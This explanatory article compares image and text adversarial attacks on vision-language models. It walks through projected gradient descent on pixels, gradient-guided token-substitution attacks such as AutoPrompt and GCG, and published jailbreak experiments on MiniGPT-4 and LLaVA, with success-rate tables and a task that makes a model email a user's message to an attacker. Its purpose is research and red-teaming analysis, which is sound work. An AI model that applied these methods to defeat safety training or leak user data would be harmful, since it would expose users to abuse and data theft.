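# Are image attacks on language models easier than text attacks because images are continuous and high-dimensional?

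## How images and text enter a language model, and how each is attacked

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, so a user can show it a photograph, ask about it and get an answer in text. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for inputs that defeat this training. An attacker who has a copy of the model can automate the search. A visual attack adjusts the pixels of an image until the model produces an output the attacker chose, and a text attack does the same with a sequence of words and word fragments.

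Attackers have usually found image attacks easier than text attacks. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tried both on one model and gave what is now the common explanation, that images are continuous and high-dimensional while text is discrete. They added that they had no theoretical guarantee, and that better methods of searching text might narrow the gap. The explanation depends on how pixels and words reach the model, which they do in quite different ways.

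### Two routes into one space

A language model reads text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. It has a table that stores an embedding, a long vector of real numbers, for each token, and the first step in reading a sentence is to look up the embeddings of its tokens. A person typing text can therefore only put vectors from the table into the model, not the vectors that lie between them.

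Images have no such table. In LLaVA, the open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, an image encoder $g$ turns the pixels $X_v$ into a grid of features, and a matrix $W$ then projects those features into the space of word embeddings:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Each vector in $H_v$ has the same length as a word embedding, so the language model can process image and text vectors as one sequence. Liu and colleagues first trained $W$ alone, then trained $W$ and the language model together, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. They compared the first stage to training a "visual tokenizer", but the term is loose because a vector in $H_v$ need not match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary.

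This adapter design has many variants. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. MiniGPT-4 can put a module called a Q-Former between encoder and projection, according to *MMNeuron* (2024), which counts projection into the word-embedding space among the dominant designs for open models. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal template. In MiniGPT-4 an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers once each pixel has its three colour values, ends up as 32 vectors. (Some models turn images into discrete tokens instead, which breaks the smooth path from pixel to output.)

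An image thus acts much like a soft prompt, which is a set of embedding vectors that someone optimises without requiring them to match tokens. But an attacker who works through pixels can get only the vectors that the encoder and projection can produce from a valid image.

### What the attacker minimises

Both attacks can share one objective. Qi and colleagues write it as

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

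Here $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the target outputs, $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y_i$ given input $x$, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of inputs the attacker may use. The loss is the quantity the attacker minimises. For a single target, it is zero when the model is certain to produce that target and about 4.6 when the probability is one in a hundred.

A target is normally several tokens long. Its probability is a product over those tokens, so the loss becomes a sum:

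$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The attacker feeds in the target itself as the preceding text, so one run of the model (a forward pass) yields every term of the loss. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) targeted only the opening of a harmful reply, because they found that a model that starts this way continues without further steering. The loss therefore measures how likely certain words are, as a stand-in for harm.

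The two attacks differ in the set $\mathcal{B}$. For an image attack, $\mathcal{B}$ contains arrays of pixel values within some range. For a text attack on $L$ positions with vocabulary $V$, it contains the $|V|^L$ possible token sequences, which is why *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) classifies the text attack as a combinatorial problem.

### Projected gradient descent on an image

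In an adapter model, every operation from the pixels to the output probabilities is differentiable. An attacker with access to the model's weights (white-box access) can therefore use a backward pass through the model to compute the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel value.

The standard way to use the gradient is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to raise a classifier's loss. An attacker who wants to lower the loss of a target output flips the sign:

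$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\left(x^{t} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the step size $\alpha$ is 1/255, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is 16/255. A forward pass gives the loss, and a backward pass gives the derivative for this pixel. If the derivative is positive, raising the value would raise the loss, so the attacker lowers the value to 99. At the same time, the attacker moves every other value one level in whichever direction lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ then limits each value to within 16 levels of where it started, which is between 84 and 116 for this pixel, and keeps all values on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 such iterations.

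The budget $\varepsilon$ began as a way to keep an altered image looking like the original. Someone attacking a chatbot through their own account may not care what the image looks like, and Carlini and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily large. A tighter budget never makes the attacker's task easier, since it shrinks the set over which the minimum is taken.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the best adversarial image, because the loss is not convex. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, though they acknowledged that isolated better solutions might exist. Their networks were small classifiers of digits and thumbnail photographs, so the result is only weak evidence that PGD is as consistent on vision-language models.

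Pixels are discrete too, since an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour. But rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most half a level, which is 1/32 of a 16/255 budget, while rounding to the nearest token can cause a much larger change.

### Why the same step fails on text

A token's number in the vocabulary is only a label, so the loss $L$ has no useful derivative with respect to it. The attacker can still compute the gradient of the loss at the token's embedding, $e_{old}$, and step to $e_{old} - \alpha \nabla_e L$. That point almost never matches a real token's embedding, so the attacker has to round to get back to text, usually to the token with the nearest embedding.

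A toy model with two-dimensional embeddings shows the problem. Let the loss at the point $(x, y)$ be $(x-1)^2 + 9y^2$, and put the current token at $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is $(-2, 0)$. The other tokens are A at $(0.5, 0.4)$, B at $(1, 0.1)$ and C at $(3, 1)$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the step leads to $(0.2, 0)$, where the loss is only 0.64, but the nearest token is still the old one, so rounding cancels the progress. Small steps add up on an image, but here the attacker can repeat the step a thousand times and still have the same token. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the step leads to $(0.5, 0)$, where the nearest token is A. Its loss is 1.69, higher than at the start, because A lies to the side of the line of the gradient step.

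Attackers have met both problems in practice. The attack in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) rounds only when the result is a sentence it has not yet tried, to avoid looping through old ones. Postponing the rounding until the end does not solve the problem either. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), moving optimised embeddings to their nearest tokens typically returned the loss to its level before optimisation. Stepping and rounding does not always fail, though. Wallace, Feng and colleagues tried it on text models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) and reported that it converged more slowly than the alternative they adopted.

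### Estimating the effect of a substitution

That alternative drops the intermediate point and scores real tokens directly. For a small move, the first-order Taylor approximation of the loss around the current embedding gives

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{new} - e_{old})^{\top} \nabla_{e} L$$

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) derived the idea in *HotFlip*, an attack on a classifier that read news articles character by character. Write the current symbol as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Swapping symbol $a$ for symbol $b$ then means adding a vector with $-1$ in place $a$ and $+1$ in place $b$, and the derivative of the loss along that vector is $\partial L/\partial x_b - \partial L/\partial x_a$. Since the embedding is the table multiplied by the one-hot vector, the chain rule turns each of these terms into a dot product of an embedding with the gradient, and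 the difference is the formula above. (Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for the largest increase in loss; an attacker with a target output looks for the largest decrease.)

With 32 positions and a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about 320,000 single-token substitutions. Testing them all exactly would take about 320,000 forward passes, but one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all of them.

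The estimates are rough, so later methods use them only to draw up a shortlist. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, rank the vocabulary by $e_{new}^{\top}\nabla_e L$ (the old embedding is the same for all candidates at a position, so it doesn't affect the ranking), take the best $k$, and run the model on each to get its true loss. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) does this with the top 50. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known text attack of 2023, also uses the gradient only for the shortlist and chooses from it by exact loss, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains.

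The toy model shows why the check is needed:

| Token | Position | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.4) | −1 | +0.69 |
| B | (1, 0.1) | −2 | −0.91 |
| C | (3, 1) | −6 | +12 |

C has by far the best estimate, which puts the loss at −5, down from 1. A negative log probability can't be below zero, and choosing C actually raises the loss to 13. An attacker who computes the exact loss for the top two candidates will pick B. The estimate is wrong because the first-order formula omits curvature, whose contribution in this example grows with the square of the distance. For C, curvature adds 18 to the loss, while the estimated change is −6.

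GCG scores each candidate token with a dot product, which mixes how well the jump to that token lines up with the downhill direction and how long the jump is. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a distant, badly aligned token can therefore outrank a close, well-aligned one. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, checked which of GCG's shortlisted substitutions lowered the loss and found them spread almost evenly over the gradient ranking. When candidates were drawn without the gradient, however, those it ranked highest accounted for more than their share of improvements. The gradient estimate therefore helps somewhat in finding promising tokens but is nearly useless for ordering them once they are shortlisted. One remedy is to average several random first-order approximations before shortlisting, as the ARCA attack does in *Automatically Auditing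 Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023).

PGD relies on the same kind of approximation, but the image attacker can make each step short enough for the approximation to hold. In a text attack, the distances between token embeddings determine the step length.

### Success, transfer and the cost of the search

An attack success rate is the share of test cases in which a judge rules that the attack worked, and studies judge this differently. Carlini and colleagues checked whether the output contained a given toxic word, and noticed a few outputs in which the model used the word and then retracted it. Qi and colleagues read outputs by hand. Success rates from different judges are not directly comparable, and a low loss alone does not count as a success under either method.

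An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can optimise an input on another model and then try it on the target. If the input works on the target, the attack transfers. Wallace and colleagues optimised a token sequence on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to make it produce racist text. They judged 63% of that model's samples racist, and 58% of the samples from the 345-million-parameter version, which they had not used in the search. Transfer is often weaker. The hardened photograph classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD but more than 64% against transferred attacks.

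All these measurements mix whether the allowed set contains a harmful input with how much computation it takes to find one. A successful attack shows that such an input exists and puts an upper limit on the computation needed, but a failed attack may mean either that there was nothing to find or that the search was poor.

Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks on cases where a solution was known to exist, so any failure meant that the attack had not found it. They built the cases by using brute force on GPT-2 to find token sequences that produced a rare (and harmless) output. ARCA, the stronger of the two existing attacks they tried, solved 11.1% of the cases when it was allowed no more tokens than the known solution used.

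A successful image attack proves that some vectors in the embedding space make the model misbehave. It doesn't prove that text can do the same, because a text attacker can only use vectors from the token embedding table. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that harmful token sequences exist as well.

In the common explanation, continuity mainly affects whether an attacker can find a harmful input, because the attacker can make small changes and keep the progress from each. High dimension at least partly affects whether such an input exists, because more adjustable numbers mean more possible inputs, one of which might be harmful.

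## The 2023 experiment that compared the two attacks

Qi and colleagues gave an image attack and a text attack the same task on the same model. It was a side experiment in a paper mostly about images, and they ran it to check what they called an "empirical intuition" that images are easier to attack. The same team, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models*, had first reported it in a June preprint, and the revised version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024. (To jailbreak a model is to get it to do things its training taught it to refuse.)

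### Two searches with one loss

The model was the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, which passes images to Vicuna, an open chatbot. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which taught it to refuse harmful requests. They did not use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Vicuna's refusals were inconsistent even without an attack, as the baseline figures below show.

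Qi and colleagues wanted a single input that would work alongside any harmful request. They prompted LLaMA-1, an early model with no safety training, and collected 66 hateful sentences: 21 about a gender, 28 about a race and 17 about humanity as a whole. (The number is 64 in the June preprint, but the success rates are the same.) These sentences were the targets $y_1, \dots, y_m$ in the loss given in the previous section. They left the user's request empty during the search, so neither attack was optimised for obeying a request. They hoped that an input which made the hateful sentences likely would make the model generally harmful, much as a few examples in a prompt can teach a model a new task.

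The image attack ran PGD for 5,000 iterations with a step size of 1/255, drawing a batch of eight sentences from the corpus at each iteration. It produced four images. Three started from a photograph of a panda, with budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and the fourth started from random noise and could take any pixel values.

For the text attack, the researchers replaced the 32 vectors that an image occupies in MiniGPT-4 with the embeddings of 32 text tokens. They searched for the tokens with the AutoPrompt method, testing a shortlist of 50 candidates for each substitution. (A shortlist of 100 did about as well but took twice as much computation.) The number of iterations and the batch size were the same as for the images, and the text could be gibberish. Testing the shortlists made the text search take about 12 times as much computation as the image search.

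The text search still ended at a higher loss than every image, including the one limited to 16/255. Running the search longer would probably not have changed this, since Qi and colleagues say the losses were fairly stable by 5,000 iterations. But the search may have missed a better sequence of 32 tokens.

### The jailbreak results are closer

Qi and colleagues tested whether the attacks made the model obey harmful requests. They wrote 40 requests in four categories, paired each one with every adversarial input, sampled ten answers per pair and judged the answers by hand. They also ran an automatic test on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. A classifier called Perspective API scored each continuation, and the last column of the table below gives the share it rated toxic in at least one of six ways.

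| Input (success rates in %) | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Malice towards humanity | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda image, no attack | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 67.2 |
| Image, unconstrained | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
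| Text, 32 tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 |

The unconstrained image beats the text in every column. Compared with the 16/255 image, the text does much better than its loss would suggest. It leads by ten points on disinformation and trails by only three on identity attacks. The two are level on RealToxicityPrompts, given standard deviations over three repeats of 1.5 points for the text and 1.0 for the image. The text is slightly ahead when scored with a second classifier, Detoxify, at 49.2% against 46.4%.

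The text attack does much worse on requests in the violence category, which accounts for almost the whole gap between the two attacks. With ten answers per request, the published percentages fit 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests in the four categories, for a total of 40 (one percentage is off by a tenth of a point). On those counts, the text attack produced 182 harmful answers out of 400 and the 16/255 image produced 268. The violence category accounts for 84 of the 86 extra harmful answers. On the other 25 requests, the text attack produced 146 harmful answers and the image produced 148.

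Some of the cells also contain little data. The column on malice towards humanity covers three requests with ten answers each, so 50.0% against 26.7% means 15 answers against 8. The text attack leads on disinformation by nine answers across nine requests. Answers to the same request tend to be similar, so differences of this size could easily change with another set of requests.

Under the text attack, the model complied with violent requests 24.0% of the time, compared with 50.1% when it was given an ordinary panda picture. This surprised Qi and colleagues, but the panda may be the wrong baseline. Without the image vectors, MiniGPT-4 is just Vicuna processing text, and Vicuna may refuse violent requests more often without a picture than with one. If Vicuna complied with, say, 15% of them on text alone, the adversarial text would have raised the rate. The tables don't include results for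 Vicuna with no image or with 32 harmless tokens, so they can't show whether the text attack lowered compliance or raised it from a lower starting point.

### A lower loss did not always mean more harm

The image rows show a similar mismatch between the loss the attacker minimised and the successes the judges counted. A looser limit on changes to the image can't raise the lowest achievable loss, yet the loosest limit doesn't produce the most successes. Success peaks at 32/255 for violence and for malice towards humanity, and at 64/255 for RealToxicityPrompts.

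One reason may be that an image optimised to produce hateful sentences can make the model rant instead of answering. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked the same 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 and reported that this kind of image weakens the model's ability to follow instructions. In one of their examples, the user asks for a computer virus and the model replies with abuse about human beings rather than code. They saw the opposite failure with images optimised to make the model agree to requests, where the model agreed but then wrote something harmless. Their own attack combined both objectives, optimised an image and a text suffix together, and succeeded 96% of the time.

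Measured success rates also depend on how strictly success is judged. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that manual evaluation has no recognised standard. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) reports low success rates for five white-box attacks on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, including a visual adversarial attack, and attributes them to its strict definition of success.

PGD on an image was clearly better than AutoPrompt at lowering this loss, but less clearly better at making the model misbehave. In all but one category, a lightly altered image did about as well as the text, and only images with larger perturbation budgets did consistently better.

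### What Qi and colleagues concluded

In the June preprint, Qi and colleagues called the loss result consistent with their initial supposition, since image input is continuous and differentiable and text is neither. In the AAAI version, they add the caveat mentioned earlier, under the heading "A Conservative Remark", that "there is no theoretical guarantee" and that better "discrete optimization techniques (developed in the future) may also narrow the gap".

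The abstract of the same version gives the common explanation without this reservation, and the claim spread in that form. By May 2024, Wang and colleagues described a "prevailing consensus" that text attacks fail against well-aligned vision-language models because text is discrete and lower-dimensional. They cited Carlini and colleagues, who had instead blamed the weakness of existing text attacks.

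### What the design held equal

The two attacks used the same model, loss, corpus, number of iterations and batch size. Each also filled 32 positions in the language model's input. A longer adversarial input gives an attacker more to adjust, so comparing a long image with a short text would have been unfair. The text attack used more computation than the image attack, so its higher loss cannot be explained by a lack of computation.

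Both attacks used 32 positions, but the image attacker adjusted 150,528 pixel values while the text attacker chose 32 tokens. By Qi and colleagues' count, there are vastly more possible images than possible texts. If high dimension helps explain why image attacks are easier, the experiment should include this difference. But the image attack was also continuous, its input passed through an encoder that the text bypassed, and Vicuna's safety training had used only text. A gap between the two attacks' results therefore doesn't show which property produced it. Optimising a soft prompt in the same 32 positions would have kept the continuity and removed the encoder, but Qi and colleagues did not include that condition.

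The experiment used the text attack only on MiniGPT-4 and tested two other models with images alone. For InstructBLIP, also built on Vicuna, the best image raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 61.3%. For a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had gone through RLHF, the share rose from 9.2% to 52.3%. The LLaVA result shows that an image can get past much firmer safety training, but without a text attack on the same model, it doesn't show which attack is easier.

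Finally, the experiment used a single algorithm, AutoPrompt, to represent all text attacks. AutoPrompt was built in 2020 to extract factual knowledge and classifications from language models that did not refuse requests. The text attack GCG came out in July 2023, a month after the preprint, but the AAAI version kept the AutoPrompt results.

### A second comparison, with a stronger text attack

A few months later another group ran a comparison that dealt with two of these limits. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, a paper they first posted in September 2023, used GCG as the text attack and LLaVA with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat as the model. They compared the attacks on three tasks:

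- In the specific-string task, the model had to answer every user request with one fixed sentence and nothing else. The test used 1,000 ordinary instructions that the attacker had not optimised on.
- In the leak-context task, the model had to copy the user's message into a correctly formatted command that would email it to the attacker.
- In the jailbreak task, the model had to make a reasonable effort to fulfil a harmful request. The attacker optimised for an agreeable opening sentence, and the researchers judged the answers to 100 new requests by hand.

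GCG learned 32 tokens to add to the end of the user's message, with the image left empty. Bailey and colleagues tried a range of GCG settings and reported the best.

| Attack (success rates in %) | Specific string | Leak context | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image, no attack | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Image, ε = 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Image, ε = 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| Image, ε = 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
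| Image, ε = 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Image, unconstrained | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Text (GCG) | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

The first two columns are the strongest evidence from 2023 that images are easier to attack than text. Changing each pixel by at most 4/255 is enough to control the model's output almost perfectly, while GCG mostly fails even with no limit on how strange its text may look.

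Part of that gap, however, comes from the scoring. The specific-string task counts only exact matches, and Bailey and colleagues note that most answers under the text attack contained the target sentence followed by extra tokens. Counting those answers as successes would have put GCG above 50%. Similarly lenient scoring would not have made up for GCG's poor result on the leak-context task. There the model often produced pieces of the command but failed to fill in the user's message, and its answers were on average about 94 single-character edits away from the target.

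The jailbreak results were close to those of the first experiment. GCG succeeded on 82 of the 100 requests, ten fewer than the best images, but more than either the 4/255 image or the unconstrained one. Bailey and colleagues attribute the unconstrained image's poor score to overfitting. Late in the search, the image made the model produce only the agreeable opening it had been optimised for and then stop, which the judges rightly counted as a failure. This happened less with GCG. The image attacker's greater ability to lower the loss was a disadvantage here, because a lower loss did not always mean a more successful jailbreak.

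Images thus have the largest advantage over text when the attacker needs exact control over a whole answer, and the smallest when the attacker only needs to get the model past its refusal. This is plausibly because a model that has agreed to help can write the rest of its answer in many acceptable ways, whereas to output a fixed string it must get every token right, whatever the user wrote.

The rows for small budgets are also awkward for the simplest form of the common explanation. An image limited to 2/255 can still vary in every one of its pixel values, so it is as high-dimensional as any other, and PGD can still follow the gradient. It nonetheless failed completely on two tasks and did far worse than GCG on the third. The attacker evidently needs enough room to move as well as many directions to move in. (Rounding may have contributed, because a budget of 2/255 leaves only five whole-number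 levels for each pixel value.)

This comparison is less well controlled than the earlier one in one respect, because the image attack probably had eight times as many positions as the text attack. Bailey and colleagues chose 32 text tokens because, they say, LLaVA turns an image into 32 tokens. That is true of MiniGPT-4 but appears to be a mistake for LLaVA. Its encoder here cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and LLaVA projects the features of each square separately. Some of the gap on the two exact-output tasks may come from this difference, and a GCG run with 256 tokens would have shown how much.

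Bailey and colleagues caution, much as Qi and colleagues do, that their results show only which attack is stronger at present and that future text attacks might do much better.

### Both papers are now history

"At present" referred to 2023, and both image and text attacks have changed since then. *PAL* (2024) introduced GCG++, a refined version of GCG. After 500 steps, GCG++ succeeded on 80% of harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 56% for plain GCG. On Vicuna-7B, the rates were 96% and 86%. GCG++ came too late for either 2023 paper to include, and Qi and colleagues used a text search even older than GCG.

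The models have changed too. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studied how well image attacks transfer, with targets including LLaVA-1.6, Idefics3 and Llama 3.2 Vision, all newer than the models in the two comparisons. It still states that simple image attacks manipulate open models more readily than sophisticated text attacks do.

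## The view that the image space itself is easier to attack

The common explanation combines two properties, continuity and high dimensionality, that don't always occur together. If an attacker can only adjust a photograph's brightness, the input is continuous but has one dimension. A book-length text is high-dimensional but discrete, because it has tens of thousands of positions and each must hold a whole token. An image has both properties, and each helps the attacker differently.

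### Continuity lets the attacker shorten a step

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the current image, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A PGD step of size $\alpha$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx -\alpha \lVert g \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \kappa$$

Here $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the pixel derivatives, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. As in the earlier token example, the curvature term grows with the square of the step's length, so it shrinks faster than the gradient term as the step gets shorter.

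Suppose $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is 50 and $\kappa$ is 50,000. With a step of 1/255, the gradient term lowers the loss by 0.20 and the curvature term raises it by 0.38, so the step fails. With a step a quarter as long, the figures are 0.05 and 0.02, and the loss falls. As long as the gradient is not zero and the pixels have room to move, some step is short enough to help. (The attacker can keep fractions of a brightness level during the search and round at the end.)

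Token substitutions can't be made arbitrarily small, so a text search may reach a sequence where no single substitution lowers the loss, even though the gradient there is far from zero. The attacker then has to change several tokens at once or temporarily accept a higher loss.

Continuity alone is not enough for an attack to succeed, though. An attacker who can change only an image's brightness also has a usable gradient, but there may be no brightness that makes the model misbehave.

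### High dimension lets tiny changes add up

The standard account of why dimension helps comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example, in their sense, is an input that a small, deliberate change causes a classifier to get wrong. They began with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If $x$ is the image, $w$ the weights and $\eta$ the attacker's change, the output is

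$$w^{\top}(x + \eta) = w^{\top}x + w^{\top}\eta$$

The attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the output as far as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every term then has the same sign:

$$w^{\top}\eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. The change to each pixel stays within $\varepsilon$ however large the image is, but the shift in the output grows with $n$.

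MiniGPT-4's input image has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose their average weight is 0.001 and an attack can change each value by up to 16/255, or about 0.063. Each change then moves the output by only about 0.00006, but together they can move it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.063, or about 9.4. If the output is the log-odds of a label, this is enough to raise the label's probability from 1% to 99%.

With random signs, most of the changes cancel. The shift averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation, if all the weights are equally large) is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.024. That would raise the probability from 1% to 1.02%. The aligned change is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times as effective.

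High dimension is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which way to change each pixel. The gradient supplies those directions, so the attacker needs continuity to make use of high dimension.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's signs. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The digits are nearly black and white, so people can still read them after this change. The method also fooled GoogLeNet, a deep photograph classifier, with a change the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

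Their control experiments support the difference between aligned and random changes. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits. Training it on adversarial examples reduced this to 17.9%, but training it on images with $\varepsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel only reduced it to 86.2%.

### The result depends on how fast the weights shrink

The shift $\varepsilon m n$ grows in proportion to $n$ only if the average weight $m$ stays the same as the image grows. But $m$ usually shrinks, because developers give units with more inputs smaller starting weights to keep their outputs from growing. If the weights shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the shift grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. If they shrink like $1/n$, it doesn't grow at all.

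The table below gives the aligned shift for a budget of 16/255, with the average weight set to 0.001 for the 224 by 224 image in each case.

| Image size | Pixel values | Constant weights | Weights shrink like 1/√n | Weights shrink like 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 448 × 448 | 602,112 | 37.8 | 18.9 | 9.4 |

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected the original argument in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Standard initialisation, the random choice of weights before training, gives each weight a variance proportional to $1/n$ and so a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Vulnerability then grows with the square root of the dimension $n$.

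They proved that the same holds for a wide class of deep networks. To first order, a change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can raise the loss by $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$, and for these networks

$$\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1 \propto \sqrt{n}$$

whatever the number and arrangement of the layers. Wider layers create more paths from a pixel to the output, but they also have smaller initial weights, and the two effects cancel.

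The proof assumes a network without loops whose units output zero for negative inputs. It also assumes that this sets half of each unit's inputs to zero. The weights must average zero, have a variance of two divided by the number of inputs, and be uncorrelated within a unit and independent between layers. Networks closely satisfy these conditions when training begins, but not afterwards. The proof also leaves out residual connections, which carry a signal around a layer instead of through it. MiniGPT-4's image encoder is a trained transformer, which relies on such connections, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Later existence theorems have often kept the assumption of random weights, including the one in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025).

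The first-order approximation assumes that a network is linear around an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for tracing the exact linear pieces of a network along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, which contradicts that assumption. Even so, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, for perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, the size of the gradient predicted a trained network's vulnerability almost perfectly. Both findings can hold if the network bends many times but keeps roughly the same overall slope. However, a budget of 16/255 is more than 12 times as large as the perturbations they tested, so the slope can change more within it.

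### Theorems that blame the geometry of the data

Other theorems make no assumptions about the network. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in a high-dimensional space, a moderately large set tends to lie close to almost every point.

The simplest case is a sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, a random point's coordinate along any given axis is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, so when $n$ is large, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. A cap around the pole that covers just 1% of the surface therefore reaches almost to the equator, so most other points on the sphere are close to the cap.

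Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to the task of telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They proved that if a classifier is right about a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

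$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33, so the distance is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528.

They also trained a network on the 500-dimensional version, and the network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet an attack found errors an average of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they trained the network on versions with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

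Images occupy a cube rather than a sphere, since each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube. Their classifier must give every point a label, and the class in question may cover at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a different label, with a probability of at least

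$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The constant $U_c$ is the highest density of the class, relative to images with uniformly random pixels. For uniformly random images, $U_c$ is 1, and the bound at a distance of 1 is 99.97%. A change of that size, spread evenly over 150,528 values, shifts each value by less than one brightness level.

Real photographs, however, unlike random pixels, cluster in a tiny part of the cube, and if $U_c$ is large enough the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The bound is also weak when the attacker is limited to a maximum change per pixel, as is usual with PGD. For a budget of 16/255 it comes to −1.47, even with $U_c = 1$. A tighter proof would still give a weak guarantee, because some classifiers are hard to attack under this limit. If a classifier uses a single pixel and switches labels at half brightness, an attacker with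 that budget can change the label of only about one random image in eight, however many other pixels there are.

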